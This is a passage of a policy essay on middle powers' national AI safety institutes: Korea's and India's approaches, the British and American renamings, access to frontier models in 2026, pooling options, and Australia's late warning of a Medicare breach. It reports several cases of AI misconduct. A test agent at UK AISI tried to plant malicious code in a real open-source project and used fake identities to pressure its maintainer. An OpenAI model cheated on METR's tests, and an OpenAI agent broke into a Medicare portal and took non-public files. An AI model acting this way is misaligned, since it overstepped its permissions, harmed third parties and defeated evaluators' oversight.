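South Korea is also the best place to check the claim that an institute invites regulation, because the National Assembly passed a broad AI law within weeks of the opening. The institute probably didn't cause the law, since Kim was already hoping on opening day that the bill would pass. The law gave the institute a legal basis and, according to ITIF's summary, made it responsible for analysing risks, developing evaluation standards and cooperating with other countries.

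Korea's AI law is deliberately lenient. Its purpose clause, in the translation that accompanies CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes both protecting human rights and "strengthening national competitiveness". When the law took effect in January 2026, the government promised companies at least a year without investigations or penalties. After that, a company that ignores an order to correct a fault can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the threshold for the law's frontier safety duties, so investors had little to fear from them.

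South Korea may not remain an AI importer for long. Herald Business' *Deputy PM Bae calls for W3.5tr investment to develop frontier AI* reports that in July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the services people use mattered more than the models behind them. But at the same briefing he called for a national programme to build frontier models. The government now plans to spend 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, on that programme from March 2027.

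The change of plan counts against the idea that a model close to the frontier is good enough. An existing national project had aimed for about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) says that Anthropic's Mythos made clear how fast the leaders were moving, and that Bae wants a frontier model partly to respond to cyber threats. If the programme succeeds, the institute may have to test models that its own government funded, built by companies it exists to support, which would make a frank report harder to publish than one about an American chatbot.

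### India built its institute as a network

India announced its institute on 30 January 2025. The government's press office said the institute would help researchers and developers build tools for AI safety (Press Information Bureau, 2025). India also announced eight projects, including one at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur on machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model).

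India's institute does most of its work outside any central office. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke model, with universities, research centres and private companies joining the hub and taking on projects. In Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, calls the institute "a virtual network of institutions", each working on a specific problem.

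A network of campuses and companies is one way to address the shortage of experts, since a professor in Jodhpur can work on deepfake detection without leaving the university. It suits research on tools better than the kind of testing UK AISI does, because a developer reluctant to show an unreleased model to one secure government team would probably be more reluctant to show it to many organizations.

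The fullest account of what the institute is for comes from the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a government committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. The committee makes the institute the main body for guiding the safe development and use of AI. It is supposed to:

- test AI systems and assess their risks;
- draft standards, measures and testing methods with regulators;
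- spread tools that check for bias or explain a system's decisions;
- train people and advise companies on voluntary safeguards;
- represent India in international forums.

The committee leaves enforcement to existing regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India in finance. It concludes that India doesn't need a separate AI law for now, and tells regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they are necessary. It also proposes a national database of AI incidents, where organisations could report problems without fear of penalties.

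One of the committee's seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", makes a milder case for adoption than its name suggests. It puts responsible innovation before caution "all other things being equal", so it favours innovation when the arguments are otherwise balanced but gives little guidance when a risk is serious. The same document lists loss of control over AI among the main risks and calls for human oversight in sensitive sectors.

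Another principle gives the moderate version: "Without trust, innovation and adoption will stagnate." In the foreword, the senior civil servant at the electronics and IT ministry goes further, warning that without safety measures, India's spending on computing, skills and applications could itself hold back adoption because of the risks to society. On this view, the institute protects an investment much larger than its own cost.

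The argument is plausible, but the committee assumes it without testing it. India's promotion of AI also depends heavily on measures unrelated to testing. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary issued for that year's summit in India, credits a "deployment-first philosophy" with achievements such as more than 38,000 specialised processors for shared use and a library of over 9,500 datasets. A safety guide won't do much for a start-up that can't afford computing power. The institute may become more useful once such firms have products to sell and customers ask whether the products work.

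### Japan, Singapore and Canada

Japan presents its institute as part of its industrial strategy. AISI Japan's briefing *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* ("About the AI Safety Institute", 2025) begins with the government's innovation strategy, where one heading pairs greater competitiveness in AI with safety and security. A later edition shows the secretariat within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA).

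Akiko Murakami, the institute's first director, kept her job as chief data officer of Sompo Japan, a large insurer. Her slides, *日本のAI戦略を支えるAI安全性についてとAI Safety Instituteのご紹介* (Murakami, 2024), list both posts and present AI safety as a support for the national AI strategy. Part-time posts like hers bring in people who know what companies need and might not give up their careers for a government salary.

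They also make the institute's independence harder to judge. A tester who goes back to a company every week may find it awkward to criticise that company's supplier. An insurer's interests are less troubling than a software vendor's, because an insurer that misjudges AI risks can lose money. Digital Watch reports that Murakami has said the institute struggles to set ordinary performance targets because AI changes so quickly, and that it may need other ways to measure success. An institute that exists partly to promote adoption could at least count how many buyers use its guidance.

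Singapore's institute is housed at Nanyang Technological University (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The country's wider approach is practical and mostly voluntary. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* single out two Singaporean toolkits, AI Verify and Veritas, that organisations can use to check the fairness and transparency of their own systems in real use. The institute's guidance on testing whole systems fits this approach well. A bank that buys a chatbot cares whether the finished service works well, and a good score for the underlying model doesn't guarantee that.

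Singapore's institute works on safety as well as adoption. According to Digital Watch, its tasks include evaluating generative AI and doing research to fill gaps in the science of AI safety. But a toolkit that a company applies to itself is limited, because the company decides what to test and whether to share the results. Buyers would learn more if the institute repeated some of the tests and published the results.

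In Canada, the change shows more in what politicians say than in what the institute does. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister in May 2025, said early on that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. A month after his appointment, Canada hosted the G7 leaders, who issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, by Kraus's count, didn't contain the word "safety". An annex set out a plan to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI.

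Canada's institute predates Solomon's appointment and sits within the federal industry department, so a minister who favours adoption could influence its work without changing its name. It has some protection because, according to Digital Watch, the government directs one stream of its projects while researchers propose another through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Solomon could reshape the first stream fairly quickly, but the second depends more on what scientists want to study. The institute also signed an agreement with its British counterpart in 2025, so the softer talk about safety at the G7 didn't end its cooperation on the subject.

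### "Safety" disappeared from the British and American names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, shortly after the Paris summit. Months later, the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes' work changed too, but not in the way the adoption view favors.

UK AISI narrowed its scope, saying it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. Kraus concedes that the new name may be mostly branding, but he considers dropping those subjects a real retreat. The institute continued its work on cyberattacks, weapons and persuasion, which the new name describes better than the old one did.

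In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a commercial and diplomatic role for the American centre. He told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST, the centre's parent agency, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the centre will advocate for American interests in international discussions about testing.

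The centre in the United States continued its technical work too. It drafted guidance on automated tests of AI models, and in December 2025 it brought foreign institutes and companies together in San Diego to compare methods. The new name may have helped it survive. Kraus reports that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and a body called a safety institute would have been an easy target for them.

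The American centre's diplomatic role gives middle powers a reason to keep their institutes' testing separate from any plans for regulation. The centre will probably be willing to compare results on a cyber evaluation with Korean or Canadian testers, but it has instructions to resist proposals for binding rules.

UK AISI has moved away from testing AI products for bias, which strengthens the moderate case for adoption work elsewhere. Hospitals and banks need such tests to know whether a product treats patients or borrowers fairly, and a country that wants to help its own buyers with them can no longer expect to rely on UK AISI. India has kept bias tests among its institute's tasks.

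## The case for pooling the work or spending the money elsewhere

An institute focused on security would do different work from one focused on adoption, but the people who propose them mostly assume that each country needs its own. Some critics think middle powers can't influence AI development much, whatever their testers find. Others would rather governments spend the money on something to bargain with, such as a supply contract, a stake in the chip industry or a model of their own. Still others value testing but see no reason for a dozen governments to test the same few models separately.

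### Leicht's argument about influence

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries other than the United States and China cannot steer what happens in those two. He addresses the essay to AI safety advocates, meaning the funders, researchers and policy groups most worried about catastrophic risks.

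He thinks advocates' reasoning is roughly that the worst risks arise when companies develop advanced models, which happens in the United States and China. Safety work in Canada or Germany would then matter only if it changed what American and Chinese developers do. On that reasoning, advocates have campaigned for laws in the EU and Britain, pressed governments to lobby Washington, and looked for signatories to a treaty.

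Leicht's main example of a law that was supposed to work this way is the EU's AI Act. A company that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and since building a separate model for Europe wouldn't make sense, the rules should change how it develops models everywhere. Leicht concedes that the Act's provisions on general-purpose models are its strongest part. But the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement, and he expects any developer that finds a rule truly burdensome to ask the American government for help.

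Leicht also thinks the method works best the first time. The EU's data protection law, GDPR, spread because officials settled the details while few politicians were paying attention, and companies then got used to complying. AI now gets far too much attention for that to happen again. He expects even less from the United Nations, which has no power over a major state that refuses to go along.

He thinks the strategy also does harm. It lets American opponents dismiss AI safety as a European import. In the middle powers, advocates ask governments to use scarce leverage with Washington on something that benefits the whole world, and ministers then trust the advocates less on other subjects.

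Much of this argument depends on Leicht's prediction that the EU will back down when a rule starts to hurt. He may well be right, but he gives no case of a frontier lab using Washington to escape the EU's rules on advanced models. He also sets a high bar for influence, by which he means slowing development or changing a company's priorities. UK AISI doesn't meet that bar when it breaks a model's safeguards and the developer repairs them, but Britain has still changed a frontier model a little, without a law or a threat.

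### An institute could fit Leicht's alternative

Leicht wants the same people to work on how AI affects their own countries. His first concern is misuse by criminals and terrorists, who may target rich populations whose governments are slow to prepare. A government that can't control the models has to pay for defences instead, and European rearmament makes this a good time to ask for the money.

Leicht also worries about the economy. If AI moves income from workers to the companies that build it, the American government can tax those companies and redistribute some of the proceeds, but the German or South Korean government would have much less to tax. He fears that badly prepared countries could also endanger everyone else, for example by starting a war because they think a rival is about to gain an AI advantage.

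He criticizes advocacy that tries to change AI development from abroad, and he doesn't discuss national institutes. If he is right, some arguments for an institute also fail, including Toby Ord's hope that one would help Australia guide the technology. The criticism doesn't apply to an institute that tells its own government what attackers can do with current models. For example, a health minister might have money to protect either hospital networks or the laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The right choice depends partly on which attacks the latest models have made easier, and somebody has to find that out.

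Leicht also doubts that the safety movement has enough capable staff to take on this work as well, and that doubt does apply to institutes. A small country may get more from its few experts if they work in its cyber agency, where they can fix problems, than if they work in a testing body whose reports the agency has to interpret.

### Import agreements and a place in the supply chain

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposes that governments sign framework agreements with the main developers to secure a supply of AI that their countries don't build. An agreement would give the government its own access on negotiated terms and set conditions for the contracts that private companies sign. He considers ordinary subscriptions too fragile for something an economy depends on, because the developer can change the price or withdraw the model.

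Leicht distinguishes three things that can go wrong for an importer, and a testing team would be of more use against some than others.

| Risk | Leicht's remedy | What testers could add |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier raises prices or provides a weaker version of the model | Avoid relying on one supplier, and build software that can switch between models | Check whether the service has got worse, and whether a rival's model would do |
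| The supplier gives foreign customers less computing power | Buy from providers in several places, and build some data centres at home | Very little |
| The exporting country cuts off access | Run national-security systems in secure data centres, and keep a less advanced developer going in a dependable ally | Find out in advance which jobs the less advanced model can handle |

Such a cut-off happened soon after Leicht wrote this, when the US Department of Commerce issued an order to Anthropic in June 2026. Ten days earlier, the company had opened its Mythos 5 model to NATO and to European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, *Access is Not Safety*, 2026). The order barred foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026), so it suspended Mythos 5 and another model,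 Fable 5, for everyone. The government lifted the order on 1 July.

This shows a weakness in import agreements. A contract with Anthropic doesn't bind the Commerce Department, and Anthropic has to obey the department whatever it has promised a customer. An agreement with the American government might help, but the closest example Leicht gives, the technology deal between Britain and the United States, had already stalled. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that siding with a superpower doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

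A country has a better chance of keeping its access if the United States needs something from it. Leicht told the interviewer Tom Reed (2026) that an AI system may design a medicine, but someone still has to test it and build the factory to make it. He thinks Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at occupying bottlenecks like these. They also make much of the equipment and memory that AI chips require. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

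Few countries have a company like ASML, and using one as leverage would be risky. Brookings advises middle powers against using their place in the supply chain to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. A bottleneck like ASML may deter a cut-off even if no one mentions it.

A buyer can't learn from any of this whether an imported model is safe to use. Chatham House advises even countries that align fully with a superpower to keep enough technical capacity at home to monitor and evaluate foreign systems. Aligning with a superpower, one of the leading alternatives to testing, would therefore still include some testing. That work doesn't require a national institute, and a procurement office with good engineers might be enough.

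### Building a frontier model together

A country that owned a frontier model wouldn't have to worry about losing access to one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin School, proposes that mid-sized economies build a frontier model together. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. No mid-sized country can catch up alone. But 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and the memo argues that a well-funded project could attract some of them.

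The plan relies on the difference between training a model and running it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary on the OECD's AI site, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, so it makes sense for countries to share that cost. Each country could then run its own copy on its own computers and keep its sensitive data at home.

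Until recently, training a frontier model required a huge number of chips in one place. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point to newer techniques that let data centres in different countries work on the same training run. They admit that nobody has yet shown the most attractive of these techniques working at the scale of the largest frontier models. The techniques also don't increase the number of chips available, and Europe has only about a tenth as much AI computing power in operation as the United States.

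In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates the price at roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half of that, $275 billion to $300 billion, would go on about three million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them, which would draw five or six gigawatts of power. Another $25 billion or so would buy up the useful parts of existing companies such as Mistral. Leicht says he is no expert on chips and claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

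Europe's current plans are far smaller. According to the OECD site's summary, five "gigafactories" (large AI data centres) would each have more than 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. Together they would hold around half a million chips, a sixth of what Leicht thinks the project needs, if the chips were comparable. The 2027 date also looks optimistic, because the European Commission opened the tender only on 30 July 2026.

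The project may face harder problems than funding. It would need American chips and, at least at first, American coding tools. The US government could withhold both, and could also offer one member a better deal to leave. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the likeliest founders and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He told Reed that the project probably won't happen, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

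Some proposals for pooling the work are more modest. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, meant to keep the market competitive and provide a fallback if the United States cut off exports again. The Norwegian government's *Canada-Norway joint statement on AI* (2026) commits ministers to explore cooperation on frontier models designed with safety in mind, but not to fund one.

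An institute is very cheap compared with any of these plans. UK AISI's planned budget comes to about $320 million over four years, and Leicht's project would cost roughly 1,500 times as much. Closing an institute would therefore cover almost none of the cost of a frontier model. The case for spending the money elsewhere is much stronger when the alternative is something like repairing hospital software, where $80 million a year would make a large difference.

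A joint model would also need testing. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey favour building one because its owners could decide how to train it and what behaviour to reward, but they say a multinational partnership wouldn't put safety first by default. Leicht wants each participating government to have a team that can translate between engineers and ministers. He would base these teams on the British taskforce that became the first AI safety institute.

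### Sharing an institute with the neighbours

Much of what an institute finds is just as useful to neighbouring countries, so they could fund the work together instead of each repeating it. For example, a model that can break into a corporate network in Oslo can do the same in Copenhagen. Brookings lists testing and large training runs among the work that middle powers could pool, with each country keeping control of how it uses the results. Chatham House suggests that a few similar countries, such as the Nordic ones, may coordinate more easily than a bloc as large and varied as the EU.

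The Nordic and Baltic countries already have a shared AI centre, New Nordics AI, which opened in Helsinki in October 2025. It brings together five national AI organisations, from Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden. The Nordic Council of Ministers provided 30 million Danish kroner, about €4 million, for 2025 to 2027. The money pays for a secretariat in Sweden and staff in each participating country, according to *Nordic Council of Ministers Approves €4 Million for Nordic-Baltic AI Center* (Werner, 2025).

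The Nordic-Baltic AI centre aims to increase the adoption of AI and make the region more competitive, according to Nordic Innovation's *New Nordic-Baltic AI center launched*. One of its first tasks was to run a network on language models. Nordic Co-operation's *Nordic ministers for culture invest in joint network for AI language models* says the network responds to the risk that models will neglect smaller languages. Sharing this work is sensible, because AI companies in San Francisco have little reason to focus on Icelandic. But the centre's budget of about €1.3 million a year is around 2% of the €60 million or more proposed for Germany's institute, and is too small to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

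Safety will get more attention in 2027, when Norway chairs the region's cooperation on digital policy. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that the minister responsible, Torgeir Micaelsen, has made the most advanced models his main priority, following an international call in September for human control of them. His announcement on 6 November included no plan for a shared institute. On the same day, a forum organised by New Nordics AI agreed on 17 recommendations. The five highlighted in New Nordics AI's *Pohjoismaiden ja Baltian maiden yhteinen tekoälyfoorumi esittelee suosituksia tekoäly-yhteistyön tiivistämiseksi* (2026) cover critical dependencies, health and social care, infrastructure, regulation and education. None of these five proposes joint testing of frontier models.

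Norway has meanwhile found another way to get help without belonging to the network of institutes. On 12 November its government and Britain's agreed to explore closer cooperation between UK AISI and a Norwegian body called AI Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* mentions sharing good practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced models can do, in wording that resembles parts of Britain's agreement with Australia. Norway may yet receive less than Australia does, because the statement is only an intention to explore cooperation.

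Testing can itself be dangerous, which is another reason to have fewer testing sites. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how AI agents under evaluation at UK AISI took unauthorised actions on the live internet in July. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the agent internet access and wasn't actively monitoring it. UK AISI found the problem itself and disclosed it. It made this mistake despite being the best-funded institute of any middle power, and a dozen small institutes would have many chances to repeat it.

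### Using the EU AI Office, hired testers or published results

EU members already pay for a shared body, the AI Office, and a national institute may duplicate some of its work. But the office's powers don't cover everything a government worries about. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* points out that Anthropic may have kept Mythos outside the AI Act's scope by confining it to a closed research preview. A member state that relied entirely on the office could then find that the office had no right to examine the model the state most wanted to know about.

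A government can also pool what it already has at home. France's institute, INESIA, brings together four existing organisations that work on cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation, and is not a separate legal entity. Germany began in a similar way. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that a small virtual team from two federal agencies was working by early August, and that the government announced Berlin as the institute's location at the end of that month.

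This is quick and avoids hiring everyone from scratch, but both German agencies also enforce rules. Pralle and colleagues worry that a developer won't show an unreleased model to people who might pass what they learn to a regulator. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies and keep anything about a particular developer to itself. That would protect the institute's access to models but make the sharing less useful.

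Governments could also hire outside testers. The US centre worked with Scale AI on its chemistry test. Independent evaluators such as METR are another option. In June, METR reported that an OpenAI model had cheated so much on METR's tests that METR couldn't reliably measure the model's abilities. In Norway, a centre at the research laboratory Simula ran Norwegian tests on 21 language models, as Simula's *State of AI in Norway* (2026) describes. Work like this can start without a new public body. But a contractor, like an institute, needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and a government that can't judge the work may pay for a weak test without realising it.

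The cheapest option is to read what others publish. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* notes that the British government sent an open letter to business leaders two days after UK AISI released its findings on Mythos. Any government could have used the same findings to write to its own companies, and a second institute would have added little to a warning that applies to everyone.

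### Secrets, and the people needed to use other countries' results

Published findings leave out whatever UK AISI shares only with the British government and the companies. A shared institute would have a similar problem. If testers found that a model could disable a type of equipment in the German power grid, German officials might not want colleagues from eight other countries to read the report. Pralle and colleagues make a related legal argument. National security remains each EU member's job, while the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the whole European market, so a danger to one country's grid might never become the AI Office's concern.

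Each country has good reason to keep some staff at home, but it doesn't need to do all the work itself. Neighbours could build tests together and run them on a shared site, and each government could then try them on its own secret systems. New Nordics AI, which has a central secretariat and staff in each country, is already organised roughly this way, but it lacks the money and the mandate for this work.

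Someone also has to judge test results from abroad, including how hard the testers tried. Wählisch suggests that Germany's institute could advise authorities on how to challenge assessments by companies and foreign institutes. In a small country, the few people judging these results would have to keep running tests themselves, or their knowledge would soon go out of date.

### Countries with few experts to pool

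Most of this debate assumes that a government has experts and must decide where to put them. One Nigerian response to Leicht is that his advice suits countries like Canada, whose interests frontier AI decision-makers at least recognise. Nigeria has some 220 million people and a strong financial technology industry, but almost no representation where governments discuss rules for AI. Its first problem is joining those discussions before others settle the rules.

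By the same account, Nigerian officials show little interest in warnings about human extinction but respond to the fear that Nigerian work and data will enrich San Francisco while Nigeria gets the disruption. That is close to Leicht's advice to start from the national interest. The disagreement is over whether a country has to choose between serving that interest and reducing global risks. An official who understands how criminals misuse AI can protect Nigerians and also contribute to international talks.

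It would be odd for a government in this position to start with a full national institute. Training a handful of people at an established institute and giving them jobs in the cyber agency or the telecoms regulator would cost far less and could start sooner. Pooling has limits here too. The Nordic centre could draw on five existing national AI organisations, but where none of the neighbours has testers, a regional body would have to borrow its first ones from elsewhere. It would also depend on those lenders to judge which risks matter, at least until its own staff had learned the work.

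## Whether an institute secures access to models and warning of incidents

Supporters of national institutes often assume that developers will share unreleased models once a country has skilled testers, and that those testers will hear early when an AI system causes trouble. Events in 2026 tested the first assumption in Britain and the second in Australia.

### Britain gained, lost and regained access within a year

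Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that UK AISI's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements with the main developers, and that only a new law could make it a right. The agreements also benefit developers, because the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities that developers can fix before customers or hackers discover them.

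The arrangement worked very well for Britain in April 2026, when UK AISI was reportedly the only foreign government body that Anthropic let test Mythos Preview, the first version of its Mythos model. The company gave the model to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 unnamed organisations. In early June Chatham House wrote that Anthropic had also offered the EU access, but that the rest of the world still had none.

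Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that after the US government lifted its June order against foreign use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved American organisations. UK AISI evidently had better access than most foreign bodies, because it was testing Mythos 5 in July, when one of its test agents attacked a real software project. It isn't clear whether the US government had made an exception for UK AISI.

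On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. British officials worried that American companies were becoming more protectionist. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others.

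At about the same time, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. Within about a week, the same institute, with the same staff and budget, got access to one company's best model and was refused another's, so the quality of its work can't explain the difference.

A possible explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An unnamed senior official said the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg,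 whose article Business Standard carried.

That policy is consistent with what happened to Mythos 5.1. It's harder to reconcile with what happened to GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had finished with that model before the British testers started. They may have, but neither government has said so.

The White House was asking to preview models first, for up to 30 days, so how much Britain lost depended on how long companies then waited to release them. If a company released a model as soon as the preview ended, British testers would start work on the same day as its first users. If it waited another few weeks, the testers would lose very little.

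Britain regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. The Indian Express reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed on 12 October that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the tests followed work with developers and the US government. Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to a Telegraph report cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He partly credited a summit with King Charles, where ministers had been able to talk to technology executives.

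Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence that everything had returned to normal. The White House's reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but Argon comes from Google, whose London-based lab has a research agreement with the AI Security Institute. Narayan didn't name all the models under test, and no one has publicly confirmed that Anthropic handed over Mythos 5.1.

The evidence for OpenAI's models is better. On 1 December UK AISI published test results for GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It plans to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

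Narayan was cautious about how long the access would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Good testing had not protected the arrangement, and restoring it took a minister's lobbying and apparently some help from the king. The institute still mattered because it gave the minister something specific to ask for and had people who could start work once access was restored.

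### Most other institutes have no reported access

Britain is only one case, so the table covers reported access to the most restricted models, Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in other countries with institutes. "None reported" means that there is no public confirmation of access, which does not prove that there was none.

| Jurisdiction | National institute | Reported access in 2026 |
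|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, since 2023 | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra; refused Mythos 5.1 in September |
| Japan | Yes, since 2024 | None reported |
| Singapore | Yes, since 2024 | None reported |
| Canada | Yes, since 2024 | None reported |
| India | Yes, announced in 2025 | None reported |
| Australia | Yes, since 2026 | None reported |
| Germany | In preparation | None reported for its own testers |
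| EU cybersecurity agency (ENISA) | Not an institute | Mythos 5 from September; not Mythos 5.1 |

On this evidence, having an institute was neither enough nor strictly necessary to get access to models. Five countries other than Britain had an institute but no reported access, while ENISA, which works on cybersecurity in general, got access to a Mythos model.

The table may leave out some access. One of the unnamed organisations that received Mythos Preview could be a Japanese or Canadian security agency, and neither the agency nor the developer would have much reason to announce it. An institute may also have tested less sensitive models before release without anyone reporting it. Chatham House's statement that the rest of the world was shut out is general and dates from June, and access may have changed since.

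ENISA's experience suggests one way an institute could help. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access in late May, after lobbying by the EU. They then spent months negotiating the type and extent of access, and the American restrictions complicated the talks. By the time ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, Anthropic had launched a newer version that ENISA couldn't access.

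UK AISI, by contrast, published its findings on Mythos Preview within six days of the model's announcement. Anthropic had worked with the institute for years and presumably knew how it would protect a model and what it would do with the results. An institute with that history doesn't have to negotiate from scratch each time. But Anthropic may also have been warier of the EU because the EU regulates AI companies, so inexperience may not fully explain ENISA's slower progress.

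### Britain's other advantages

UK AISI has far more money than most other institutes, it started first, and Britain has close security ties with the United States. These differences, and perhaps others, could explain its access even if being a national institute did not help.

An early start isn't enough to secure access to models. Japan and Singapore set up institutes within about six months of Britain, yet neither has reported access to Mythos. Britain also had Rishi Sunak's agreement with the labs, which Japan and Singapore may not have matched.

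Security ties aren't enough either. Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain and the United States but have no reported access. Those ties also didn't stop the White House from asking companies to keep models from British testers. They may have made the request easier to reverse, since British ministers could raise it with an administration they already worked with closely.

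Money is harder to rule out, because none of the other countries in the table is known to spend close to £60m a year on its institute. A large budget pays for specialists whose findings developers want, and for computers secure enough to hold an unreleased model. It wasn't enough to get access to Mythos 5.1, but it may well be necessary for access to most other models.

Britain is the only country in the table with all three advantages, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed. A government founding an institute now could match Britain's budget, but it has missed the chance to start in 2023 and can't quickly build closer ties with the United States. It should expect less access than UK AISI has, at least for the first few years.

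Some private organisations now have deeper access than any foreign government is known to have. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can see source code, training data and unfinished models, and can question OpenAI's researchers. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI was under political pressure after its agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under an accord with the White House.

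This suggests that developers give outsiders access when they find the outsiders useful or when their own government expects it. A national institute won't necessarily meet either condition. A middle power may still benefit from the private evaluators' work, because OpenAI expects that work to result in public reports. But METR has no duty to tell the Canadian government anything it leaves out of a report, while a Canadian institute would at least work for Canada.

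### Australia's institute was told late about the Medicare breach

An institute is also supposed to bring advance warning of incidents. Australia had an institute when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government's websites in June 2026, but OpenAI didn't contact the institute.

The agent was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

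Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, and nobody noticed it that day.

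Services Australia's security team found the email the next afternoon during a routine check of the inbox. The team started validating the report after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

The institute therefore learned of the breach about three months after it happened. The delay had three parts, and each would have needed a different remedy.

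| Period | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of agents by OpenAI |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 days | A deadline for reporting |
| From the email to word reaching the institute | 9 days | A direct contact, and faster handling in Canberra |

An institute could have helped mainly in the last nine days. If OpenAI had written to the institute's director as well as to a public inbox, senior officials might have known that morning. Some of this delay was the Australian government's fault, since its staff had the email and took days to pass the news on. Setting up a direct contact for AI companies would be cheap, and the cyber security coordinator's office could do the job as well as an institute.

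Even a meeting with OpenAI's chief executive didn't produce a warning. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the email, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a copy of a news report on the aggregator HeadTopics. The report doesn't say whether Altman knew about the breach at the time.

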